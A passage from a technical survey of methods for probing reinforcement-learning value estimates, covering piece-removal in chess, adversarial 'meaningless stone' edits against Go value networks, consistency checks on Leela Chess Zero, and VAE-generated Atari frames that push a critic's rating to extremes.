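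Letcher and colleagues also prove when the ambiguity disappears. In a finite, deterministic environment, the Q-values for one generic goal determine where every action leads. In a finite environment with randomness, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. In a small grid world called FourRooms, they recovered the rules almost perfectly from the Q-values for one goal when moves were deterministic, four goals when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly shows that fully determining an environment's rules from policies requires the optimal policy for multiple goals. Crafter has creatures that move at random and a very large number of states. Its agent had one reward function, and a PPO critic returns a single number per state instead of a Q-value for each action. These guarantees give only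 sufficient conditions, so the critic might still encode some of the game's dynamics, but a handful of orderings can't establish that it does.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a less demanding definition of the term. It doesn't require the network to predict what actions do, only that its internal activations represent the state of the world. Good performance is not enough, because a lookup table can predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. A simple function, such as a linear one, has to recover a feature of the world from the activations, and the network has learned that feature only if no equally simple function can recover it from the input.

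The symbolic input in Crafter already has separate entries for diamonds and pickaxes, so finding either of them inside the critic would not show that the critic had learned it. "The agent can mine this diamond" is a better feature to look for because it requires both a diamond and a pickaxe, and no weighted sum of the two entries equals it in all four combinations. A researcher could train a linear classifier on the critic's hidden layers to detect this feature, then change it there to see whether V̂ changes. Naderi and colleagues tested only the critic's inputs and outputs.

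## Searching for board edits that change a value network's estimate

A position in Go or chess is a list of named parts, so a researcher can edit it as easily as a Crafter inventory. Choosing the edit is much harder than in Crafter, where the researchers knew which tool went with which mineral. On a Go board with a hundred stones, almost any empty point could be the one that changes the value network's estimate, so researchers have to search for it.

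The usual methods for attacking image networks don't carry over to boards. They compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the output, and then shift every pixel slightly in the most effective direction. A point on a board can't change slightly, because it is empty, black or white. The network's inputs also depend on one another. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, whose network reads 17 grids of zeros and ones covering the last eight positions. The same stone usually appears in several grids, so changing one entry alone produces an input that matches no real game.

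Small edits are also hard to define, since every added stone is visible and a single one can decide the game. The researcher therefore has to try legal edits one by one. A game of Go has about 300 positions with about 150 available moves in each, so adding one black and one white stone in every possible way would produce about 300 × 150 × 150 = 6.75 million edited boards per game.

### Removing one piece

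The simplest search removes each piece in turn. The chess engine Stockfish has a command that does this with its evaluation network. It evaluates the current position with the network, takes one piece off the board, runs the network again, records the difference and puts the piece back. It repeats this for every piece except the kings. The command doesn't look ahead, so each number it prints is a change in the network's own estimate, measured in pawns from White's point of view.

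Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the developers' note that introduced the feature, with an example position in which White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's queen 5.04, compared with the nine that beginners learn. The black pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17, although Black's pieces should have negative values because they normally make White's position worse. By the network's estimate, White is better off with that pawn on the board.

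The pawn stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so removing it puts White's king in check. But it is Black's turn to move, and White can't legally end a move with its king in check. The +1.17 therefore comes from comparing a real position with one that can't occur in a game. The current code skips the kings but doesn't check that the other edits produce legal positions.

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, used the same subtraction on positions from grandmaster games but skipped removals that made the position illegal. They also replaced the bare network with Stockfish 17 searching to a depth of 20, and obtained almost 24 million piece values. They could not compute about 1% of the values, partly because of illegal positions and partly because Stockfish's results vary on several processor cores. In about 1.6% of cases, removing a piece changed the evaluation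 by more than five times the piece's standard value.

When a piece is removed, the change in the bare network's estimate shows how much that estimate depends on the piece, while the change in the full search's evaluation is better evidence of what the piece is worth. If removing a knight lowers the network's estimate by one pawn and the searched evaluation by six, the network probably undervalues that knight by about five pawns. Tang and colleagues report only searched values and the predictions of a network they trained on them.

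Removing one piece at a time gives misleading results when two pieces do the same job. Suppose White has a king and two rooks against a lone king. Either rook is enough to win, so removing one leaves White's winning probability close to 1, and both rooks appear to be worth nothing. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) avoids this by removing many groups of pieces and averaging what each piece adds. With no rooks the game is a draw, which counts as 0.5. The first rook put back adds 0.5 and the second adds 0. Each rook comes first in half of the possible orders, so each averages 0.25.

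Spinnato points out that the averaged score no longer measures what would happen if the piece disappeared from this particular position. The score also depends on many boards that no game would reach. When a removal produces an illegal board, the program gives the move to the other player. If the board is still illegal, the program assigns it a value of 0.5, a default chosen by the researcher rather than computed by the engine. Each additional piece doubles the number of possible groups, so Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings.

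### Adding stones that should not matter

Removing a piece usually changes the true value of a position, so even a perfect value network's estimate would change. Lan and colleagues looked for edits that leave both players' chances unchanged, because any large shift in the estimate must then be an error.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more territory wins. A stone placed inside territory that already belongs to one side usually wastes a turn. A person can often see this immediately, even when the whole position is too complicated for them to judge.

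The researchers tested four programs modelled on AlphaZero. Each uses a single network that returns both a policy and a value between 0 and 1 that estimates the win rate of the player to move. The programs choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each simulation follows a promising line of moves to a new position, evaluates it with the network, and averages the result into the estimates for the earlier positions. With one simulation, the program's estimate is the network's output.

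Lan and colleagues searched for edits that make the value estimate wrong (a value attack) and edits that make the program choose a losing move (a policy attack). The rest of this section is mostly about the value attack.

An edit adds two moves to the end of the game record, so the same player is to move before and after it. In the one-stone version, one player adds a stone and the other passes. In the two-stone version, each player adds a stone. The edited boards are reachable in play, but good players would hardly ever make the added moves.

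Nobody knows the true value of most Go positions, so the method needs an examiner, a stronger evaluator that judges whether an edit changed the position. Lan and colleagues used KataGo, the strongest of the four programs, with 800 simulations per position. Let W(s) be the examiner's estimate for position s, and V̂(s) the estimate of the network under attack. A value attack succeeds if three conditions hold:

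- The examiner's estimate barely changes: |W(s') − W(s)| ≤ 0.1.
- The network was about right before the edit: |V̂(s) − W(s)| ≤ 0.15.
- The network is badly wrong after the edit: |V̂(s') − W(s')| ≥ 0.5, or 0.7 in a stricter version.

In the two-stone version, each stone must also be meaningless on its own, meaning that playing it changes the examiner's estimate by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. Without this rule, a strong black move and a strong white reply could cancel out, leaving the win rate the same but the position very different. The researchers also allowed stones only on points that KataGo's territory output assigned to one side with a score of at least 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

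Together, these conditions guarantee that the network's own estimate moves by at least 0.25, or by 0.45 in the stricter version. The network's error after the edit is at least 0.5, of which at most 0.1 can come from a change in the examiner's estimate and at most 0.15 from the error the network already had. The estimate probably crosses from winning to losing in most successful cases, but the conditions don't require it.

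The examiner can also be wrong, because the added stones may cause errors in the network it relies on. Lan and colleagues therefore give the examiner a hint by playing its best move from the original position on the edited board and evaluating the result. Suppose the examiner first gives the edited board a win rate of 0.30, but after the hinted move the opponent's win rate is only 0.08. The player who made the move then has a win rate of 0.92, which replaces the 0.30.

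The hint lets the method find errors even when the attacked program and the examiner are the same. However, the method always keeps the higher of the two numbers, so the hint can correct an examiner's estimate that is too low for the player to move, but not one that is too high.

### Filtering candidates before calling the examiner

Running the examiner on every edited board would be very slow, since each call takes 800 simulations. Lan and colleagues use two shortcuts.

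The first is to search backwards from the end of the game. If a stone on some point still gains something late in the game, it would very probably have gained something earlier too, when less of the board was settled. Once the program finds that a point matters, it can usually skip that point in earlier positions. The researchers prove that this works under assumptions that hold in most Go positions, one of which is that an extra stone never hurts its owner.

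The second shortcut rejects most candidates without running the examiner on them. The distance between the network's estimate for the edited board and the examiner's estimate for the original board has two parts:

V̂(s') − W(s) = [V̂(s') − W(s')] + [W(s') − W(s)]

In a successful attack, the first bracket is at least 0.5 in size, and the second is at most 0.1. The second can cancel no more than 0.1 of the first, so

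|V̂(s') − W(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

With the stricter threshold of 0.7, the bound is 0.6. The program has already computed W(s), and computing V̂(s') takes a single run of the attacked network when that network plays without search. Any candidate below the bound cannot succeed, so the program discards it. Lan and colleagues report that this removes more than 99% of candidates.

Take an invented position where the examiner gives the player to move a win rate of 0.92 and the network gives 0.88. The two differ by only 0.04, so the network counts as right and the search can begin. It tries three edits:

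| Edit | Network's estimate after the edit | Distance from 0.92 | Examiner's estimate after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.11 | not needed | Discarded by the filter |
| B | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.40 | Discarded, because the edit really changed the position |
| C | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.89 | Success, because the network is wrong by 0.59 |

Edits B and C lower the network's estimate by almost the same amount, so without the examiner they would look equally good as counterfactual states. But edit B did worsen the player's prospects, and the network's estimate was nearly right, while its estimate for C was badly wrong. Edit C would still fail the stricter test, because its error of 0.59 is below 0.7.

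When Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo's network with the 0.5 threshold, they ran the network 6,152 times and called the examiner 68 times per game on average. If an examiner call takes as much computation as 800 network runs, the total is equivalent to about 60,600 network runs. Calling the examiner on all 6,152 boards would have taken the equivalent of about 4.9 million runs, roughly 80 times as much.

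### Results for four Go networks

The main test used 99 games, including AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, games between AlphaGo programs, and games by human professionals. A game counted as a success if the search found at least one position that met all the conditions. The search tried one stone first and tried two only if that failed.

| Network | One stone, error ≥ 0.5 | Up to two stones, error ≥ 0.5 | One stone, error ≥ 0.7 | Up to two stones, error ≥ 0.7 |
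|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 86% | 94% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 65% | 87% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when an error of 0.9 was required, the two-stone attack on KataGo's value estimate succeeded in 62% of games. These results are for networks from 2022 or earlier, playing without search, and a newer network could do better or worse.

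A stronger program did not necessarily have a more reliable value estimate. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 simulations, but its value estimate was easier to corrupt. In the policy attack, however, KataGo's choice of move was the hardest to corrupt. This supports the earlier point that findings about an agent's actions do not carry over to its value estimates.

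The attacks' success also depended on the type of game. Averaged over the four networks, the stricter one-stone value attack succeeded in 60% of games between AlphaGo Master and human champions, compared with 78% to 90% in the other four sets of games. Lan and colleagues suspected that lopsided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious. They tested this by generating games between a strong and a weak version of KataGo. The attacks rarely worked when the weak version used only five simulations, and they succeeded more often as it got stronger.

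The success rates show that errors exist in nearly every game, but not how common they are. Even after meaningful moves and positions too hard for the examiner's own network were filtered out, an average game contained about 600,000 candidate boards, and one bad estimate was enough for a success. If a network misjudged just one candidate in 100,000, and its errors were independent, 99.8% of games would contain at least one error. Independence is unrealistic because neighbouring candidates share most of their stones, but the calculation shows that a success rate near 100% is compatible with a very accurate network.

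The number of boards searched before finding an error gives a rough idea of how common a network's errors are. With the 0.5 threshold, the search evaluated an average of 40 boards against CGI and more than 37,000 against Leela Zero, so CGI's errors must have been common, at least near the end of games.

Lan and colleagues also checked whether people would agree that the added stones were meaningless. They showed 100 random examples from all their experiments to three amateur players, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. The players quickly confirmed that the stones were meaningless in 90 of the examples, and they accepted the other 10 after more thought and discussion. In one of the harder cases, the added white stone could capture a black one, which gained White a little territory but too little to affect the result.

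Adding a stone also changes the game's recent history. The networks take the latest moves as input, and after the edit these include the meaningless stone. An estimate might therefore change because of where the stone is or because it was just played. Lan and colleagues found that the second explanation matters for the policy. When they averaged the network's policy over two versions of the same board with different move orders, the success rate of the one-stone policy attack fell from 84% to 58%. They report no such test for the value estimate. Presenting the same stones as older moves would show how much of the value shift comes from the board itself.

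### Chess positions with equal values by rule

An examiner is useful only if it is more reliable than the network it judges. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids the need for an examiner by using pairs of chess positions that should have the same value under the rules of the game. If an engine gives the two positions different values, at least one value must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

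They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network and MCTS. Its values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the researchers read them after a search of 400 positions, called nodes. They used four checks:

- In the mirroring check, White and Black exchange set-ups, and the player to move changes too.
- In the board-transformation check, the researchers rotate or reflect a position without pawns or castling rights. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so without them the orientation of the board doesn't matter.
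- In the forced-move check, a player has only one legal move. The value should be the same before and after it.
- In the recommended-move check, the player makes the engine's preferred move, which should also leave the value nearly unchanged.

Most of these changes are large. A rotation moves almost every piece, so the new position is far from the old one by the distance measure used for counterfactual states. The correct value stays the same, as it does with Lan's edits.

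For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The board transformations needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random pawnless positions with eight pieces each. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in value.

| Check | Positions | Difference > 0.05 | Difference > 0.25 | Difference > 0.5 |
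|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |

Unlike the figures for Go, these percentages measure how often errors occur in a defined sample of positions. Large errors were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is 180. Two estimates that differ by 0.5 can't both be within 0.25 of the same correct value, so each of these pairs contains an error of at least 0.25. Leela's scale is twice as wide as the win-rate scale in the Go study, so an error of 0.25 here corresponds to 0.125 there.

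Board transformations may have failed most often because of the positions tested rather than the symmetry. Leela's training data probably included few random pawnless positions, so extrapolation error could explain part of the difference. The researchers also kept the worst of seven comparisons for each position, which raises the failure rate. Mirroring may have failed less often because networks modelled on AlphaZero generally receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image can be almost identical as inputs.

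It also matters which value the engine is supposed to estimate. Symmetric chess positions have the same optimal value, but not necessarily the same value under Leela's own policy (v_π). If Leela lost more often from a rotated board, a critic that estimated v_π should give that board a lower value. Forced moves avoid this problem because every policy has to play the only legal move.

With recommended moves, the inconsistency may instead come from the choice of move. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, which was correct because the move allowed White to force checkmate. The first estimate was too optimistic about the recommended move.

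Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that searches for worse failures. They started with 1,000 random pawnless boards, kept the ones whose values changed most after a 180-degree rotation, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. Over 20 generations, this produced boards with increasingly large inconsistencies. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, the share of boards with a difference above 0.5 rose from 0.05% under random sampling to between 0.2% and 0.5% in three runs of the algorithm. The algorithm needs only the engine's outputs, and it works on discrete boards, where a gradient method cannot.

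### How search affects value errors

Search reduces these errors by replacing the network's judgement of one position with an average over many later ones. Lan and colleagues measured the effect by attacking KataGo's value estimate in 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, with a required error of 0.5:

| Simulations per position | One stone | Up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
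| 5 | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% |

The fall from 100% to 58% is clear, but the 58% is imprecise because it represents 11 of 19 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 77%. The paper's abstract describes the 58% as the share of games in which KataGo plays a losing move, but the detailed results list it under the value attack. The policy attack reached 68% at 50 simulations.

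Fluri and colleagues found a much steeper improvement when they varied Leela's search on the recommended-move check:

| Nodes searched | Difference > 0.05 | Difference > 0.25 | Difference > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

A search of 100 nodes removed about 98% of the largest differences but less than half of the smallest. Part of this improvement must come from better moves, since the network picks worse moves without search. Beyond 400 nodes, the number of failures fell more slowly, by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 for eight times as much search.

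The two sets of results are compatible because one counts affected positions and the other counts affected games. Suppose a game contains 100 bad estimates among its 600,000 candidate positions, and search corrects 99 of them. The error rate falls by 99%, but an attacker who needs only one bad estimate can still find it. Search therefore reduces the number of affected games much less than the number of affected positions.

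Fluri and colleagues regard their tests of Stockfish 15.1 as slight evidence that the number of nodes searched matters more than a well-trained evaluation function. They compared a version that uses a neural network with one that uses an older, handwritten evaluation function. They adjusted the searches until both versions matched Leela's strength, which took about 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the handwritten function. Board transformations changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of positions for the network version and 0.4% for the handwritten one. When they cut the handwritten version to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 6.9%.

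Other groups' work also suggests that shallow search explains many inconsistencies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Méndez and colleagues that tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every symmetry tested. When Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found the same deviations at the original depth of 10 half-moves, but far fewer with deeper searches and positions from real games. They reported that every position has some depth beyond which the differences disappear.

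Deeper search makes the engine's final estimate more consistent but doesn't change the network. To learn what the critic depends on, a researcher has to examine its output without search and compare it with the searched value. *Search-contempt* (2025), which proposes a new search method for training chess engines, gives an example from a game an engine played against itself. The network evaluated one position at 0.004, almost exactly even, while search evaluated it at −0.82, close to a certain loss. One move later, the network's own estimate had fallen to about −0.34.

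*Search-contempt* also offers an explanation for why training doesn't remove such errors. In ordinary self-play, the search avoids these tricky positions, so they seldom appear in the network's training games. The proposed method seeks them out so that the next round of training can correct the errors. Lan and colleagues similarly suggest training on the boards they found.

Value networks can also misjudge rare patterns in Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports inaccurate value estimates in a problem that involves ishinoshita, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures stones in return. It suggests that the pattern may be too rare in the training data. The problem comes from a book for human players, so nobody edited the board to mislead the network.

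Some measurements change little with the amount of search. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds moves to Go positions and measures the change in KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. The resulting measure of board tension remained stable when the search grew from 20 to 200 visits for the original position and from 2 to 20 for each edited one. This measure combines the effects of many edits and uses the ownership output instead of the value estimate, so its stability does not show that KataGo's value estimate is right for any single edited board.

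## Generating frames that a critic rates high or low

Many agents take screen pixels as input instead of a board or a list of variables, so a researcher has to edit pixels to change a state. Unlike Go stones, pixels can change by small amounts, so a program can use the gradient of the critic's output to adjust them.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used gradients to create frames with extreme action values. In some frames every action has a high value, in some every action has a low value, and in others one action is very good and another very bad. The search adjusts the latent code of a generator rather than adjusting the pixels directly. The generator is a model trained on recorded frames that turns this code, a short vector, into a new frame.

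### Why a direct pixel search fails

The direct method, activation maximisation, comes from research on image classifiers. It starts from random noise and follows the gradient to raise a chosen output. With some smoothing, this can produce pictures that show what a classifier responds to.

When Rupprecht and colleagues applied the method to a DQN, the result looked nothing like a frame from the game. They tried penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image, and randomly shifting, rotating, scaling and cropping it, but the results were just as bad. They concluded that the features an agent learns are not complex enough to rebuild a frame. A Pong agent, for example, can play well by tracking the ball and the paddles, so the rest of the image has little effect on its output and the search can leave it wrong.

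Smoothing can't supply the missing information because it applies to pictures in general. A Pong frame must contain two paddles, a ball and a score, each in a permitted place, so the search needs a model that has learned this from real frames.

### The variational autoencoder

Rupprecht and colleagues based their generator on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. In their version, an encoder compresses a frame into a latent code of 100 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from the code.

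For each of the code's 100 coordinates, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder receives μ + σ·z, where z is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the decoder has to rebuild the frame from any code near the mean, it learns to produce similar frames from nearby codes.

An ordinary autoencoder has no such requirement. Olson and colleagues note that its latent space is full of "holes", which are codes that decode to unrealistic states. A VAE reduces this problem by adding a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for codes that stray from a standard Gaussian. For one coordinate, the penalty is

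KL = ½·(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, 2 when μ = 2 and σ = 1, and about 1.8 when μ = 0 and σ = 0.1. It therefore discourages codes that lie far from the centre or are so narrow that gaps open between them. After training, a random draw from the Gaussian should decode to something close to a real frame, which gives the search a reasonable starting point.

The training set was 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, in which it took a random action one time in ten. The generator therefore learns roughly the distribution of states the agent normally visits, plus some that the random actions lead to.

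### The three training losses

A plain VAE tends to produce blurry frames and lose small objects. To keep the details that affect the agent, Rupprecht and colleagues trained their generator on the sum of three losses:

L = L_p + 0.001·L_a + 0.0001·KL

The reconstruction loss L_p is the squared error between the original and rebuilt pixels, with each pixel weighted by its saliency. A pixel's saliency measures how strongly the agent's output responds to that pixel, and the weights add up to 1 over the frame. Suppose the ball covers four pixels in a frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056. With equal weights, the ball has 0.06% of the total weight, so the VAE can leave it out with little increase in the loss. If 30% of the saliency falls on the ball, its weight is about 530 times larger. In Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, most of the weight fell on the submarine and nearby enemies.

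The agreement loss L_a is the sum of squared differences between the agent's outputs on the original frame and its outputs on the reconstruction. For a DQN, these outputs are the Q-values, the highest of which is used as the value estimate V̂. The loss penalises a reconstruction that looks right but changes the agent's estimates.

The KL penalty is the one described above. Its small weight lets the other two losses shape the codes while keeping them close enough to the Gaussian for random draws to work.

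The saliency weights are small for objects the agent ignores, so the generator can blur or omit those objects with little penalty. An object missing from the generated frames may therefore be one the generator never learned to draw.

### The search and its targets

Once the generator is trained, the search keeps the weights of both the generator and the agent fixed and changes only the latent distribution x = (μ, σ). It uses gradient descent to minimise

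E(x) = T(A(g(x))) + α·KL(x).

Here g(x) is the generated frame, A returns the agent's outputs for that frame, and T is the target function. The KL term keeps x near the Gaussian, where the decoder was trained, and α sets the term's weight. At each step the program generates a frame, runs the agent on it, and passes the gradient of E back through the agent and the decoder to x.

For low-value frames, T is a soft maximum of the Q-values q₁, …, q_m:

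T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢ·exp(β·qᵢ) / Σ exp(β·qᵢ)

This is a weighted average in which higher Q-values get more weight, and β controls how much more. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 1, 2 and 4, and β = 1. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 54.60, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, and the soft maximum is 3.65. With β = 5 it is 4.00 to two decimals. The other targets use the same idea:

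| Quantity | Frames it is used to find | Value at β = 1 | Value as β grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum, minimised | Every action has a low value | 3.65 | 4 |
| Soft minimum, maximised | Every action has a high value | 1.36 | 1 |
| Soft maximum minus soft minimum, maximised | One action is good and another bad | 2.28 | 3 |
| Q-value of one action, maximised | That action has a high value | 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2 or 4 |

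The formula for E is a minimisation, so a quantity to be maximised gets a minus sign. Another pair of targets raises or lowers the sum of the Q-values, which is proportional to the expected value of a random action.

Not all of these targets act on the value estimate. In a DQN, minimising the soft maximum lowers V̂ itself, apart from the small gap between 3.65 and 4. Raising the lowest Q-value or the Q-value of a single action also pushes V̂ up, because V̂ is at least as high as every Q-value. The spread does not determine V̂, since two frames can have the same gap between actions and very different value estimates.

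The critic of an actor-critic agent returns only one number. The soft maximum of one number is that number, so the low-value target becomes V̂. The spread of one number is always zero, so when Rupprecht and colleagues ran the spread target on ACKTR, an actor-critic agent, the search must have used its action outputs, not its value estimate. The resulting Seaquest frames showed low oxygen or enemies close to the submarine.

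### Frames from the Atari games

The main agents were DQNs, trained separately for each of about 50 Atari games. In Seaquest, the low-value search produced a frame from just before the player loses, and in another game it produced one with no points left to score. In Kung Fu Master, the spread target produced a frame in which enemies approach from both sides while the player's health is low, so the order of attack is critical.

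Realistic frames are not evidence of a good critic. Rupprecht and colleagues obtained reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, where their DQN had not learned a meaningful policy. The realism comes from the generator, and the critic only affects which of the generator's possible frames is chosen.

They also checked that the search wasn't just returning training frames. For each generated sample, they found the closest training frame and counted the pixels that differed from it by at least 25%. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed, and 73% of the samples differed in more than a fifth of their pixels. This rules out simple copying but doesn't show that the new frames are possible in the game, because blur and misplaced objects also count as differences. Comparing newly recorded frames with the training frames in the same way would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

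### Playing from reconstructed frames

To measure what the generator loses, Rupprecht and colleagues had the agent play complete games while it received only reconstructions of the real frames. If the reconstructions kept everything the agent needs, its score would not change. The table gives average scores over 20 runs:

| What the agent received | Pong | Q*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
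| Reconstructions from a plain VAE | −8 | 26 | 95 |
| Reconstructions, saliency-weighted loss only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| Reconstructions, all losses | 14 | 31 | 109 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning comfortably to losing when it played from the plain VAE's reconstructions, most likely because they often left out the ball. The saliency weights recovered 12 of the 22 lost points, and the full method recovered the rest. In Q*bert, the full method recovered only 5 of the 38 lost points, so its reconstructions still lacked something the agent needed. Q*bert frames generated to get an extreme rating are therefore weaker evidence of how the agent values real play.

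The test measures actions rather than values. If a reconstruction raised all the agent's Q-values by 3, the ranking of the actions and the score would stay the same, but V̂ would be wrong by 3. A direct test would compare V̂ on real frames held out from the generator's training with V̂ on their reconstructions.

The agent also played from reconstructions of frames from ordinary games. A search for extreme values moves away from those frames, towards codes where the decoder and the critic may both be less accurate.

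### Low oxygen in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the submarine's crew suffocates unless the player surfaces for air in time. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames that maximised each action's Q-value, and many of these frames showed a low or nearly empty oxygen meter. Low oxygen is a good reason to choose "up", but it also appeared in the frames for all the other actions, which suggested that the DQN had not learned how important it is to surface.

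They then ran the agent several times and found that suffocation, not collision with enemies, was the main cause of death. They point out that someone could have spotted the flaw in the 10,000 training frames, but looking through a handful of generated ones is much easier.

The runs confirm that the agent has a problem with oxygen, but they are weaker evidence about its value estimates. An agent that often suffocates records many frames with low oxygen, so its generator will produce such frames even when the search does not favor them. The researchers do not report how often low oxygen appears in frames decoded from random codes. If the rate is the same as in the high-value frames, the meter probably does not affect the critic's estimate. If the high-value frames show low oxygen more often, low oxygen may raise the estimate.

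The high estimates may not be errors. Running out of air in Seaquest carries no negative reward, so the agent loses only the points it would have scored later. The researchers trained their DQNs with a discount factor of 0.95, so a point scored 60 steps later counts for less than 5% of an immediate one. A submarine with little air and several enemies in its sights may truly have a high discounted value. In that case the discount factor is at fault, and a perfectly accurate critic would lead to the same frames.

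Generated frames can't be checked with rollouts, because a frame is only a picture and the emulator needs the complete internal state of the game. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They use a second policy to lead the agent into unfamiliar states through allowed actions, so the agent can play on from there.

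### Missing pedestrians in a driving simulator

Rupprecht and colleagues also trained actor-critic agents to drive fast in a 3D simulator without hitting pedestrians. For one agent, they searched for frames that would make it brake, so the search targeted the agent's action rather than the value estimate. Most of the frames showed cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent tended to brake for no reason.

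A second agent learned to drive among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Its input was a sequence of four frames in which colours marked each object's type. This time the researchers searched for states where the agent expected a low return. The frames contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed a person about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision is. They moved it to a simulator where people cross while looking at their phones, and the car ran people over, though they do not report how often.

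The prediction was correct, but the missing pedestrians have at least three possible explanations. The critic may not lower its estimate when someone is in danger, which is what the researchers inferred. The generator may be unable to draw a pedestrian in front of a moving car, because careful pedestrians rarely step there and the training frames would contain few or no examples. Or the saliency weights may have led the generator to neglect pedestrians because the agent gave them little attention. A collision in the new simulator is compatible with all three, because a driver with no experience of careless pedestrians may hit one whatever value its critic estimates.

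The published figure also shows only 16 frames. If one in ten low-value frames showed a pedestrian in danger, a set of 16 would contain none about 19% of the time.

The researchers could test the critic more directly without a generator. They could record the frames just before a collision in the simulator with distracted pedestrians, remove the pedestrian from a copy of each frame, and compare the critic's value estimates for the two versions. If the estimates were nearly equal, the critic would be failing to respond to the danger.

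### From extreme states to counterfactual states

This method produces extreme states, not counterfactual ones. The search starts from a random code, has no original frame to stay close to, and pushes the value as far as the KL term allows. A low-value Seaquest frame may differ from an ordinary one in oxygen level, number of enemies and submarine position at once, so it is unclear which of these lowered the estimate.

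Three changes would turn it into a search for counterfactual states. The procedure below is derived from the two formulas, and Rupprecht and colleagues did not test it. Let c be the encoder's code for a recorded frame s, using the means μ and ignoring the noise.

1. The search starts from c instead of a random code.
2. A chosen value τ replaces the extreme target, with a penalty of (V̂(g(c')) − τ)² for missing it.
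3. A penalty on the distance from c replaces the penalty on the distance from the Gaussian.

Together these give

minimise ‖c' − c‖² + λ·(V̂(g(c')) − τ)² over all codes c'.

This is the general formula for a counterfactual state, with the edited frame written as s' = g(c') and the distance measured between codes. The third change is needed because the KL term pulls every coordinate towards 0. If a coordinate of c equals 2 and has no effect on V̂, moving it to 0 would reduce the KL term by 2, so the search would change an irrelevant part of the frame. With the new penalty, the coordinate stays at 2. A researcher could still keep a small KL term to stop c' from moving into regions where the decoder works badly.

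The reconstruction is the right baseline for measuring the shift. Suppose V̂ is 2.0 for the recorded frame, 1.7 for its reconstruction g(c), and 1.2 for the edited frame. Passing the frame through the generator lowered the estimate by 0.3, and the edit lowered it by a further 0.5.

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, use nearly the same objective on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Like a critic, the network returns a single number. Their generator is a diffusion autoencoder, which produces an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. A semantic code guides the steps, and a separate code stores the fine detail. The search starts from the photograph's own codes and changes only the semantic one. It minimises the squared difference between the estimated and target ages plus a small multiple of the distance between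 the old and new codes, and stops once the estimate is close enough to the target.

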